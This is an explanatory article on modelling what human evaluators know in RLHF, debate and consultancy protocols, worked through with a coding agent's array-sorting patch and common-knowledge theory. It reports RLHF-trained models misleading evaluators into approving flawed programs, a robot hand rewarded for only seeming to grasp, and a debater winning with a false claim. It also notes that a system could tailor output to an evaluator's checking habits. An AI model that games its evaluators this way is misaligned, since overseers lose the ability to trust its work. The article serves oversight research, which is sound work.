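# How AI systems should model what a human evaluator already knows, in oversight and debate protocols

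## What does an AI system need to know about the person who judges it?

Developers of AI systems rely on people to rate answers during training, compare models before release, and approve or reject individual pieces of work once a system is in use. A person in any of these roles is an evaluator. Her verdict depends on what she already knows as well as on the system's output. An explanation that is clear to a specialist may leave a newcomer with a false picture and no sense that anything is missing. An AI system that writes for an evaluator therefore works with some representation of what she knows and believes. This evaluator model may be explicit, such as a stored profile, or implicit in habits from training, such as how much the system explains by default.

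### Human approval as a training signal

The best-known way to train on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) outlines the method in three steps. Developers first train a model to imitate demonstrations. They then train a second model, the reward model, on people's choices between pairs of outputs. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its outputs score well with the reward model.

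Training an AI system on human approval suits tasks that people cannot perform but can recognise when done well. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip. The paper also notes that the method is limited because an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to detect, in which case approving the answer rewards the flaw too.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators believed it was holding the ball and gave positive feedback. They wanted the hand to grasp the ball, but they rewarded what they believed had happened.

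Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured a similar effect on computer programs. Ten students had up to ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could write tests and run it. The students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs written after training, although the share of correct programs had barely changed. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The models were small by present standards, and the training reward was a stand-in for the evaluators' judgment. A program earned it by passing two very simple tests, because a pilot study had found that the students mostly wrote simple tests. The figures are a poor guide to the error rate with a current system, but they show how training can fit a model to the checks its evaluators happen to make.

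Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot fully check. Writers disagree about what the supervisor lacks. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote a 2016 definition in which human oversight is scarce and a 2022 definition in which the system may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm people long before its difficulty does, and note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) suggests that an AI system's advantage probably lies less in computation than in facts that humans have not learned. This lack of facts matters most for a model of the evaluator, because one sentence can often supply a missing fact if somebody notices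 it is missing.

### Debate and consultancy

Debate is one proposal for helping an evaluator judge questions beyond her own competence. In the version that Irving and colleagues describe, two AI systems each state an answer to a question and take turns making short statements, and then a judge picks the winner. The judge is the evaluator, and is human unless the text says otherwise. Developers train each system to win. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

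"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge did not have to think of passports herself, because a debater who stood to gain from the point raised it. She also did not have to read everything relevant to the two places, because the debaters followed a single line of argument until they reached a statement she could judge.

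Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. In most experiments, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that ordinary use of AI often has the same structure as consultancy, since a person decides alone whether to accept one model's answer. The programmer in the example below is in that position.

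In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman reported a test of both protocols in which people, many of them from a university debating team, played every role. The debaters had read a long story, but the judge saw only the excerpts they quoted. In the later stages, judges reached about 84% accuracy with debate, roughly ten points higher than with consultancy, and the debates were only 68% as long. Bowman attributed the extra length of consultancies to the judge having to ask about every consideration herself. Even after months of practice, judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions.

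A newer comparison, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), also favours debate for human judges. Debate's advantage over consultancy may come partly from making the consultant defend falsehoods, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a consultancy without that requirement. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading laboratory using such protocols in production.

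### A patch with five premises

Suppose a programmer maintains a small shop's ordering software. The program keeps the day's orders in an array (a numbered list) in order of arrival, and the dispatch code reads that array to decide which parcel leaves first. She asks an AI coding agent for a panel that shows the ten largest orders. The agent writes a patch (a small set of changes to the code) that sorts the array by value with JavaScript's built-in sort() and displays the first ten entries. She must approve the patch before it goes into the program.

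The argument that the patch is safe relies on five premises, that is, statements that it uses without proving them:

1. Every order has a value, stored as a number.
2. The comparison rule in the patch puts larger values first.
3. The panel displays correctly when there are fewer than ten orders.
4. The function sort() changes its input: it rearranges the array that it receives and makes no copy.
5. The panel code runs only after all other code that needs the order of arrival has finished with the array.

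According to MDN's *Array.prototype.sort()*, a reference page for web developers, sort() sorts an array in place and returns that same array. This is easy to miss because other array functions, such as map(), return a new array, and a line that stores the result of sort() under a new name looks as if it creates a second list. Programmers who want a sorted copy can use toSorted() instead.

The timing matters only because sort() reorders the original array. If it made a copy, the panel could run at any hour without disturbing dispatch. A programmer who thinks it does make a copy will read the premise about timing as harmless. She will not ask whether another script reads the array later in the day, a question she could probably answer better than the agent.

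### Four things the agent might represent

The agent's model of its evaluator, a programmer, could record what she knows. She wrote the dispatch code and has used arrays for years, so the agent doesn't need to explain either.

The system should record her false beliefs separately from the gaps in her knowledge, because ignorance and error lead to different behaviour. A programmer who doesn't know what sort() does to its input may look it up, but one who is sure that it returns a new copy has no reason to, and a summary that only mentions sorting will fit her false belief. False beliefs also change what her verdict means. Lang and Forré propose that if developers know an evaluator believed the robot hand had grasped the ball, they should treat her approval as approval of grasping, not of what the hand did. Similarly, a programmer who approves the patch believing that the array stays intact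 has shown that she accepts a panel that leaves the array alone, but not that she accepts one that rearranges it.

The agent also needs to know what the programmer thinks it knows. If she thinks it has read every script that touches the array, she will take its silence about later scripts to mean that they have no problems. If it has seen only half of the code, she will be relying on a check that nobody made. Beliefs of this kind affect how people work. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026), participants explained that they could give the agent "fuzzier instructions" because it already had context from their files.

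The system also needs to know how she gets from these beliefs to a verdict, which depends partly on what she cares about and partly on how she checks the work. Lang and Forré separate what an evaluator cares about from what she believes. Two programmers who agree about what a patch does may still disagree about whether it is acceptable. As for checking, the students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a finding by Dhanorkar and colleagues that developers sometimes took passing tests as evidence that unfamiliar agent-written code was correct. A test of the new panel would pass whether or not sort() had disturbed the dispatch order, so a programmer with this habit would see it pass and approve the patch.

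Asking evaluators how they reason may not show how they actually judge. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who rated independent reasoning above tests and explanations when they approve AI-written changes. These are self-reports from a different population than the students, and nobody observed the practitioners reviewing. A system could also abuse an accurate record of an evaluator's habits by tailoring its output to get past them.

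### Explaining too little and explaining too much

Suppose the agent assumes the programmer knows what sort() does to its input. It then writes in its summary that the patch sorts the orders by value, shows the first ten and runs after dispatch. All of this may be true, but the programmer approves the patch without having seen its main risk.

Human review of AI-written code does not guarantee that the reviewer understands it. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged agent-written changes in public projects that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards about 14% in early 2026, the usual rate for human-written changes. Most such changes therefore now get some human review, though the researchers warn that some trends in such data reverse depending on the method of counting. Balepur and colleagues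 tested understanding by having 54 computer science students build a small web game. One group used an agent that edited their files, showed each edit for approval and summarised what it had done. The other group used a chatbot that offered only generic snippets, so they wrote the code themselves. The agent's users finished the task faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about their own code. Those who accepted edits file by file understood more than those who let edits through automatically, but they also had stronger backgrounds, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average.

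Explaining all five premises every time helps only as far as the programmer has the attention to read them. If she reads two of the five explanations with care, and nothing tells her which ones matter, she reads the one about sort() with a probability of 2/5. For a patch with twenty premises, the probability is 1/10. Real readers choose less randomly than this, but they are still more likely to miss a given explanation when there are more of them. Agarwal and colleagues describe a long line of research in which reviewers' attention is the bottleneck and larger changes are harder to review. Among the agent users whom Balepur and colleagues studied, those whose code had fewer lines and a smaller share of comments understood it better. This is only weak evidence, because the study had 27 participants and did not assign comments at random. One participant said that comments had made it easy to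 see where to add features, but that the code as a whole was still hard to understand because parts of it had not been reviewed.

Both mistakes lead to the same approval an informed programmer would have given a sound patch. A reward model trained only on approvals cannot distinguish these cases, so more feedback of the same kind will not correct the agent's picture of her.

### Agreeing first, or assuming and testing

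One remedy is for the agent and the programmer to go through all five premises before the argument starts, until each accepts them and knows that the other does. In its strictest form, this means common knowledge, where everyone knows the premises, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on indefinitely. The later argument then doesn't depend on guesses about which premises she accepts. The drawback is that she spends time on four premises that may never have been in doubt.

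The other remedy is an assume-and-test procedure, in which the agent assumes she knows a premise, tests that assumption, and explains the premise if the test fails. Before asking for approval, it might ask her what order the array will be in once the panel has run. If she answers "by value", the agent moves on. If she answers "order of arrival", it explains sort(), and she can then consider which other scripts use the array. This takes one question, and she gets the explanation when she has a reason to read it.

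Who starts the test affects which misunderstandings it can find. Zhang and colleagues have the human begin with a high-level argument and question whichever premise or inference she likes, so that each check stays small. This works for doubts she already has, but a programmer who is wrongly certain that sort() makes a copy won't think to ask about it, so somebody else must raise the point. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors have the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it without AI assistance, and that work on it stop if they can't. Few organisations could do this for every patch.

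In the shop's case, assuming premises and testing them clearly takes less work than agreeing on them beforehand. But tests, like agreements, cover only the premises that somebody thought to include, and an agent with a poor model of the programmer will test the wrong ones. Developers therefore also need to work out which of the programmer's beliefs, expectations and habits the evaluator model has to contain, in what form, and how they would find out that the model is wrong.

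## When are premises shared, and what does it cost to reach agreement?

Suppose the coding agent and the programmer go through the patch's five premises before she reviews it, and both accept the fourth, that sort() rearranges the array it receives. Each also needs some idea of what the other has accepted. If the agent can't tell that she knows what sort() does, it will explain it again later. If she can't tell that the agent knows it too, she may take its silence about sort() for a mistake. Economists, linguists and philosophers distinguish several degrees to which people can share a premise. The stronger degrees take far more communication to reach, if people can reach them at all.

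### Knowledge about knowledge

The standard formal treatment starts with a set of possible states of the world. A proposition is the set of states in which it is true. In each state, a person has a possibility set, which contains every state she cannot rule out, and she knows a proposition if it is true throughout that set. In a slightly simplified version of the notation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), K_a(A) is the set of states in which the agent knows A, and K_p(A) is the set in which the programmer does. The degrees of sharing are then:

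- Mutual knowledge, where both know A: M¹(A) = K_a(A) ∩ K_p(A).
- Second-level mutual knowledge, where both know that both know A: M²(A) = K_a(M¹(A)) ∩ K_p(M¹(A)). Each further level applies the same step to the level before.
- Common knowledge, where every level holds at once: C(A) = M¹(A) ∩ M²(A) ∩ M³(A) ∩ …

An old puzzle shows why the higher levels matter. Two people at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces, and nobody can see her own face. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until the messy ones have wiped their faces. Each messy diner already knows that somebody is messy, because she can see the other's face. At the first ring, neither moves. Each then realizes that she must be messy too, because otherwise the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped her own at the first ring. At the second ring, both wipe their faces.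 Without the announcement, they could not have reasoned this way, because neither knew that the other knew somebody was messy.

People can't think through infinitely many levels one by one, but the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1969 that they don't have to, because a single public event can imply all of them. The event must be evident to everyone, everyone must be able to tell that it is, and everyone must be able to draw the same conclusion from it. The cook's announcement meets these conditions, but a link to the sort() documentation in a patch summary doesn't, because the agent has no sign that the programmer opened it.

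This model of knowledge usually assumes that a person who does not know something knows that she does not know it, which may not be true of an evaluator. A programmer who is wrongly sure that sort() returns a copy, for example, thinks she knows something she doesn't. Theorists can represent her by dropping the requirement that whatever a person "knows" is true, which turns the model into one of belief. A programmer who has never considered whether sort() changes its input is harder to represent. According to the same encyclopedia entry, Dekel and co-authors showed in 1998 that standard models of this kind cannot represent unawareness.

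### Common ground and common p-belief

In ordinary conversation, people rely on a looser standard, common ground. *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2024) gives the example of Betty, who emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men now know about her visit, but neither knows that the other does. If she had sent one email to both, her visit would have become common ground between them.

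The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defines common ground as what the parties mutually accept. To accept a proposition is to treat it as true for the purposes of the conversation, usually because one believes it, but sometimes as a working hypothesis. In the simplest version of his account, the common ground is a set of possible worlds, and an assertion removes the worlds in which it is false. But according to the encyclopedia entry, this set is the same whether the parties share it openly or merely happen to believe the same things, so it leaves out the difference between Betty's two ways of writing.

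The psycholinguist Herbert Clark holds that every joint action, however small, depends on common ground. He rejected the infinite hierarchy as a description of people's minds because it would require infinite mental capacity. In *Uncommon Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) finds this objection weak. He points out that he knows there is not exactly one unicorn, not exactly two, and so on without end, with no apparent strain on his memory. Bach and Harnish avoid the issue by defining mutual belief with only three levels.

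Common ground can also be false. Fred and Barney may take it for granted between them that Napoleon was Greek, but this can't be common knowledge, because nobody can know a falsehood.

In 1989, the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet studied another way to relax common knowledge, which keeps every level but allows some doubt at each. A person p-believes a proposition if she assigns it a probability of at least p, given her information. A proposition is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on. With p = 0.95, the agent could be 95% sure that the programmer knows what sort() does, and she could be 95% sure that the agent is that confident. An agent can rarely be certain of what the programmer knows, but it can estimate these probabilities from past reviews.

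### Why more confirmations don't help

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that a long chain of confirmations can fall far short of common knowledge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his game, Lizzi and Joanna want to have dinner wherever their favourite chef is working that day. He is at restaurant A with probability 0.51 and at restaurant B with probability 0.49. If they meet where he is, each gains 2. Otherwise they gain nothing, except that whoever goes to B without the other loses 4 because she has to pay for expensive parking.

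Only Lizzi hears where the chef is. If he is at B, she emails Joanna. Their computers automatically confirm every message, including the confirmations, and each message has a small probability ε of not arriving. If the first message arrives, Joanna knows that the chef is at B. If her confirmation arrives, Lizzi knows that Joanna knows, and if the next one arrives, Joanna knows that Lizzi knows this. Each arrival adds a level of knowledge, and common knowledge would take infinitely many. But eventually a message is lost, and whoever sent the last one never learns whether it arrived.

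One might expect seventeen confirmations to be enough for dinner. Rubinstein proved that perfectly rational players would still act as if they had exchanged no messages at all. The proof works up the chain:

1. If Joanna receives nothing, the chef is probably at A, where Lizzi would then go. Joanna goes to A.
2. Suppose Lizzi has emailed and received no confirmation. Either her message failed, which has probability ε, or it arrived and the confirmation failed, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The probability that her own message failed is therefore 1/(2 − ε), slightly more than half. In that case Joanna goes to A, so going to B would give Lizzi less than −4 × ½ + 2 × ½ = −1 on average. Going to A costs her nothing, so she goes there.
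3. If Joanna has received the first message but no reply to her confirmation, she makes the same calculation about Lizzi, and also goes to A. The argument repeats for every later message.

Lizzi and Joanna could do better without confirmations. If Lizzi sends a single message and the computers send no replies, she can go to B expecting Joanna to be there with probability 1 − ε. For ε = 0.01, her expected payoff is 2 × 0.99 − 4 × 0.01 = 1.94, and Joanna has every reason to go to B when she reads the message. Monderer and Samet proved more generally that, in the version without replies, both going to B is a stable plan when there is sufficiently high common p-belief about where the chef is.

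Rubinstein noted that real people were unlikely to behave as his proof requires, and Binmore and Samuelson later showed that long chains of confirmations don't arise if sending or reading messages takes effort. Even so, the game shows that a premise won't become common knowledge through a thread in which the programmer confirms that she has read about sort(), the agent confirms that it has seen her confirmation, and so on, however long the thread gets.

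### Do people ever have common knowledge?

Lederman argues that even face-to-face contact fails to give two people full knowledge of each other's view of something they are looking at together. In one example, Roman and Columba are on a game show. They first see a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast, then one with a 300 cm mast. If the second mast is taller and both press a button, each wins $1,000. Anyone who presses alone pays $100, and both pay $100 if they both press when the second mast isn't taller. The second mast is obviously taller, and each sees the other looking at it.

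But eyesight varies a little from person to person. Lederman assumes, roughly in line with experiments on perception, that people can just about notice a 3% difference in height. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows, it looks 291 cm tall to Columba. If it did, then for all she would know, it would look 3% shorter still to him. Each further level of knowledge about knowledge takes off another 3%. After 37 steps the height is 0.97³⁷ × 300 cm, or about 97 cm, which is below the first mast. At the 38th level of mutual knowledge, they cannot rule out that the mast is shorter than 100 cm, so they lack common knowledge that it is taller.

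The argument extends to other things people perceive, including the sound of words and even whether the other person is a thinking being. Lederman says the argument suggests that people never have common knowledge, but does not prove it, because it relies on strong assumptions about what is public between them. Immerman replied in 2021 that the argument fails wherever people know of gaps in the range of possibilities. If Roman and Columba knew that somebody had stolen all boats with masts between 100 and 300 cm, the argument could not cross that gap in small steps. This reply seems strongest for typed text, since a reader does not imagine a series of words gradually changing from "in place" to "a copy".

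Nagel (2024), in *Common knowledge and its limits*, objects to the definition that Lederman attacks. On her account, people who notice something together share a single state of knowing, which signals such as eye contact make possible, rather than a hierarchy of separate thoughts about each other's thoughts. If she is right, people may lack that hierarchy and still have common knowledge in the everyday sense.

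Lederman explains how people can coordinate without common knowledge. To press his button, Roman only needs to know that Columba will press hers. He can infer this from experience, since people usually do their part when an outcome is obviously best for everyone, much as he can work out how to use an unfamiliar door handle. When people do reason about each other's knowledge, a few levels may be enough, and Lederman suggests that two might be enough for common ground in conversation. He is less satisfied with common p-belief, because the results that support it assume that the players are commonly certain of other things, such as the payoffs and each other's rationality, and his sailboat argument also counts against common certainty.

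For the patch, two or three levels are enough to prevent the mistakes that matter. The programmer has to know that sort() rearranges the array. The agent has to know that she knows this before it leaves out the explanation. To interpret the omission correctly, she has to know that the agent is relying on her knowledge. Further levels would not change what either of them does.

### Agreeing on starting points before arguing

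A protocol can establish which premises the parties share by making them state their premises. The Dutch argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst included this step in their model of a critical discussion, an ideal procedure for resolving a disagreement on its merits. The parties first establish that they disagree. In the opening stage, they decide who will defend the claim and who will question it, which rules they will follow, and which propositions both accept. They then argue, and finally they settle who has prevailed.

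If the other party later challenges a premise the defender relies on, the two check whether it is on the list of accepted propositions. If it is, the challenge fails. The defender may not present a premise as agreed when it wasn't, and the other party may not withdraw an agreed one because the argument has gone against her. An agent that followed these rules could not treat the timing of the panel as settled unless the programmer had accepted that premise.

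In the opening stage, the parties must foresee which premises they will need. That is feasible for a patch with five premises, but less so for an argument that takes unexpected turns. In the holiday debate that Irving and colleagues describe, nobody would have listed passport processing times beforehand. People can also agree on the words of a premise while understanding them differently. The programmer could accept that "the patch sorts the orders by value" while imagining that it creates a second list.

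### Agreement without giving reasons

It would save a great deal of work if the parties could exchange conclusions instead of premises. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that under certain conditions, two people who know each other's conclusions cannot disagree. His theorem concerns the probabilities that they assign to some event, such as "this patch will disturb the dispatch order", and it has the following assumptions:

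- There are finitely many possible states of the world.
- Before receiving any private information, both people assign the same probabilities to these states, and none has probability zero. This is the common prior.
- Each person's possibility sets divide the states into separate groups, or cells, which together form her partition. She knows which cell she is in but cannot tell the states within it apart. Both people know both partitions, and this is itself common knowledge.
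- Both update their probabilities by Bayes' rule, which here means ruling out the states that their information excludes and rescaling the rest.
- The resulting probabilities are common knowledge between them.

Under these assumptions, the two probabilities are equal. The smallest set of states that is common knowledge between the two people consists of whole cells of the first person's partition. She must assign the event the same probability, q, in every one of these cells, because otherwise q would not be common knowledge. Her probability for the event given the whole set is therefore also q. The same argument applies to the second person's partition and probability. Since both started with the same prior, they have the same probability for the event given the whole set, so the second person's probability is also q.

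The theorem leaves two main explanations for lasting disagreement between rational people. Either their probabilities are not common knowledge, or they started with different priors. Defenders of the common prior argue that people's probabilities should differ only when their information differs. Critics reply that this argument merely restates the assumption of a common prior.

Aumann's theorem describes people who already have common knowledge of each other's probabilities. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 how people can reach that common knowledge by announcing their probabilities in turn. In an example with nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9, Anna's partition is {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9}, and Ben's is {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8}, {9}. They want to know the probability that the state is 3 or 4. The true state is 1.

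Anna knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, so her probability is 1/3. Ben knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so his is 1/2. Each can work out the other's probability before anyone speaks, yet they disagree. But Ben does not know that Anna knows his probability. He thinks the state might be 4, in which case she would think it might be 5 or 6, where his probability would be 0. Their probabilities are therefore mutual knowledge but not common knowledge, so the theorem does not yet apply.

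| Announcement | What becomes public |
|---|---|
| Anna: 1/3 | The state is not 7, 8 or 9, where she would have said 0. |
| Ben: 1/2 | The state is not 5 or 6, where he would now have said 0. |
| Anna: 1/3 | The state is not 4, where she would now have said 1. |
| Ben: 1/3 | Nothing new. They agree. |

Neither of them learns anything about the state from the first two announcements, but these determine what Anna would say next if the state were 4. When she repeats her number, Ben can exclude 4, and he changes his mind even though she has given no reason for her view.

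An AI system and its evaluator would struggle to copy this, because Anna's unchanged answer is informative only because Ben knows exactly what she would have said in every other state. If the agent repeats that a patch is safe, the programmer does not know what it would have said if another script read the array later in the day.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the parties have pooled what they know. Suppose Anna and Ben each see one of two coins and want to know whether the coins match. Each gives a probability of 1/2 whatever they see, so they agree at once and their announcements reveal nothing. If either had said "heads" or "tails", the other would have known the answer.

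### The number of messages

Four announcements were enough for nine states, but real questions involve far more states. In 2005, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved a bound on the number of messages that does not depend on the number of states. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) states the result this way. Two people with a common prior need to exchange only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages for their estimates to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 1/(0.05 × 0.01) = 2,000 messages, up to a constant factor. Halving ε to 0.05 raises the figure to 8,000.

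This is an upper bound, so many pairs would finish sooner. It is still encouraging for the theory of oversight, because the bound does not grow with the complexity of the subject. It is much less encouraging as a model of a programmer reviewing a patch, because she won't exchange 2,000 estimates with an agent, and she does not update by Bayes' rule over every possible state of her software.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) relaxes that last demand. It replaces full Bayesian rationality with calibration conditions that a party can meet with a feasible amount of computation. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days for which she predicts a 70% chance of rain. She doesn't need a prior over all possible worlds, and other people can check her record. The paper avoids the usual measure, expected calibration error, partly because no method can keep it low enough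 when an adversary chooses the outcomes. Alternatives include the distance between a forecaster's predictions and the nearest perfectly calibrated ones.

In one of the paper's settings, a party responds with an action instead of a probability. This is closer to code review, where a programmer approves or rejects a patch. For this setting, the paper uses a version of decision calibration, which means that predictions are reliable for the decisions people base on them.

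A later paper, *Collaborative Prediction* (2025), takes up the problem of the two coins. It notes that the earlier work relaxes Bayesian rationality but doesn't address whether the parties combine their information. It proves results on this question for protocols in which the amount of communication doesn't depend on the number of variables in the data, and these results also apply to Bayesian reasoners. They cannot guarantee complete pooling in every case, though, because Anna and Ben are perfect Bayesians and still stop at 1/2.

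Calibration is a more realistic requirement than Bayesian rationality, but checking it requires a record of predictions and outcomes, and in scalable oversight the outcomes may remain unknown for a long time. A good record also provides little evidence about any particular premise. If a programmer is 95% sure of each of twenty facts about JavaScript and wrong about one, she is perfectly calibrated, but her error could be about whether sort() modifies its input.

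### Agreement without a common prior

Nayebi does not assume a common prior, arguing that people rarely share one even with each other and that nobody can expect an AI system to share one with every user. In his analysis, N participants, some human and some AI, each start with their own probabilities and must agree on M quantities, one for each task. They have agreed once their estimates for every task are within that task's margin ε of each other with probability greater than 1 − δ.

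He proves that fully rational participants with unlimited computing power can reach agreement after a number of messages of the order

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²),

where D is the number of possible states in the largest task. For one person, one AI system and one task, the order is D + 1/(ε²δ²). With the same margins as before, the second part is 1/(0.01 × 0.0025) = 40,000, compared with Aaronson's 2,000.

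The term D matters more because it grows quickly. Five premises that may each be true or false give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, twenty give about a million, and thirty give more than a billion. So the work needed to reach agreement is proportional to the number of states but exponential in the number of independent premises. It depends on D because the participants start with different priors, and the proof relies on their finding a common one along the way. Nayebi shows they can do this with high probability however far apart they begin.

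An upper bound doesn't rule out a better protocol, but Nayebi's lower bound shows that no protocol can avoid the overhead that comes with exponentially many tasks or participants. If the participants have limited computing power and their messages are noisy, they can still probably agree, but only after a further exponential slowdown. These bounds come from the first version of the analysis, which Nayebi later revised as *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025).

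Nayebi presents his setting as a best case, so anything inefficient there should be avoided in practice. Useful agreement may still be possible despite the bounds, because few evaluators need to agree with an AI system about everything. If only two of the twenty premises affect dispatch, the programmer can ignore most of the million combinations. But somebody has to work out which two, and agreement protocols don't help with that.

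Like Aumann and Aaronson, Nayebi also assumes that the participants know each other's initial partitions, and this assumption matters even more for evaluator models. Before the exchange began, the agent would need an accurate model of the limits of the programmer's knowledge, including which states of the software she can tell apart. An agent with such a model could already pick out most of the premises that need explaining.

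### Agreeing on something false

Even if a protocol met all these conditions without effort, the parties could still agree on a falsehood. In the exchange between Anna and Ben, the state is 1, so the proposition that it is 3 or 4 is false, yet both end up giving that proposition a probability of 1/3. Neither has made a mistake, because their combined information does not determine whether the proposition is true.

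*Tractable Agreement Protocols* and *Collaborative Prediction* both describe Aumann's theorem as requiring a prior that is common and correct. Two people's probabilities will be equal under any common prior, but only a correct one gives a reason to trust the number they agree on. If both start out wrongly 99% sure that sort() returns a copy, they will agree immediately, and exchanging more opinions will not change their minds.

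The same can happen in an opening stage. If the agent's training data and the programmer's memory contain the same mistake about sort(), both will accept the false premise as common ground, and under the rules of the discussion neither may challenge it later. Anyone could expose the error by sorting a list of three numbers and printing the original list, but people seldom run such a test when they already agree.

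## What do debate protocols assume about what the judge knows?

The participants in a debate don't have to agree on the premises beforehand, because a premise needs attention only if one debater disputes it. This avoids most of the work of reaching agreement, but the whole debate can then depend on the judge's answer to one small question. She has to be able to answer it correctly, and the debaters have to predict her answer.

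### How a dispute narrows

In the game Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a debater who switches to a different argument loses. This rule keeps the debate on a single path from the question to a claim the judge can settle.

One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, claims there are 32 primes from 1 to 128, when there are really 31. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 32. At least one count is therefore wrong, and Bob, her opponent, points to it. Alice must then split that half in the same way. She can choose where to put the extra prime, and she puts it at 91, which looks prime but is 7 × 13.

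| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–128 | 32 | 31 |
| 65–128 | 14 | 13 |
| 65–96 | 7 | 6 |
| 81–96 | 3 | 2 |
| 89–96 | 2 | 1 |
| 89–92 | 2 | 1 |
| 91–92 | 1 | 0 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

After seven steps, the judge only has to decide whether 91 is prime. A range of a billion numbers would take about thirty steps. She doesn't have to count the primes herself. Bob wins if she tries dividing 91 by 7, but if she assumes 91 is prime because it looks prime, Alice wins with a false total, even though Bob found the error at every step.

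So the judge has to check the last claim herself. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which draws on tests with code and logic problems, advises developers to find out whether a judge checks criticisms or simply takes the critic's word. There are also claims that no judge can check. Irving and colleagues point out that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

A debate ends when one debater resigns because they no longer believe another statement could change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't decide when to stop, because she might feel sure too early. In the holiday debate, she might have felt sure of Bali before anyone mentioned her passport, and sure of Alaska before she heard about the expedited service. The resignation rule relies on each debater's model of the judge. If Bob assumes she knows that 91 is 7 × 13, he may leave out the one short statement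 that would have won him the debate. If he thinks she would never follow the multiplication, he may resign when he could have won.

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to show which questions this kind of narrowing allows a judge to answer. They replace the judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. H alone can answer the questions in the class P. If one AI system may supply evidence x for H to check, the pair can answer the questions in NP, where the answer is yes if some x makes H(q, x) true. With two debaters, Alice needs an x for which H(q, x, y) is true whatever reply y Bob gives. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory,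 however long it takes. Perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns is one such problem.

The theorem assumes perfect play and allows a different judge H for each problem. AI developers can't choose a judge this way, because a person already has her own knowledge and false beliefs. Irving and colleagues present the result only as an analogy.

Because people's time is expensive, one proposal is to train a reward model on the human judge's verdicts and let it decide most debates. The model could average out the judge's occasional errors, but if she consistently mistakes 91 for a prime, it would learn to do the same.

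### A judge who updates on facts

In their first experiment, Irving and colleagues used an image classifier as the judge. It had to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels that the debaters chose. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned this set-up into a general model called feature debate. A world w is an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The question asks for the value of some function f(w), also between 0 and 1. The debaters know w, but the judge has only a prior over possible worlds. The debaters announce answers a₁ and a₂ and then take turns revealing features until each has revealed N of them. The judge updates on all 2N features and arrives at an estimate f̂. The first debater's payoff is

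|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|,

which is positive if her answer is closer to the judge's estimate than her opponent's is. The second debater's payoff is the negative of this. Kovařík and Carey assume that nobody lies about a feature, because the judge can check one feature and penalise a lie.

If f depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal all of them, whatever the other does. The judge's estimate will then equal f(w), so the best answer to give at the start is the true one.

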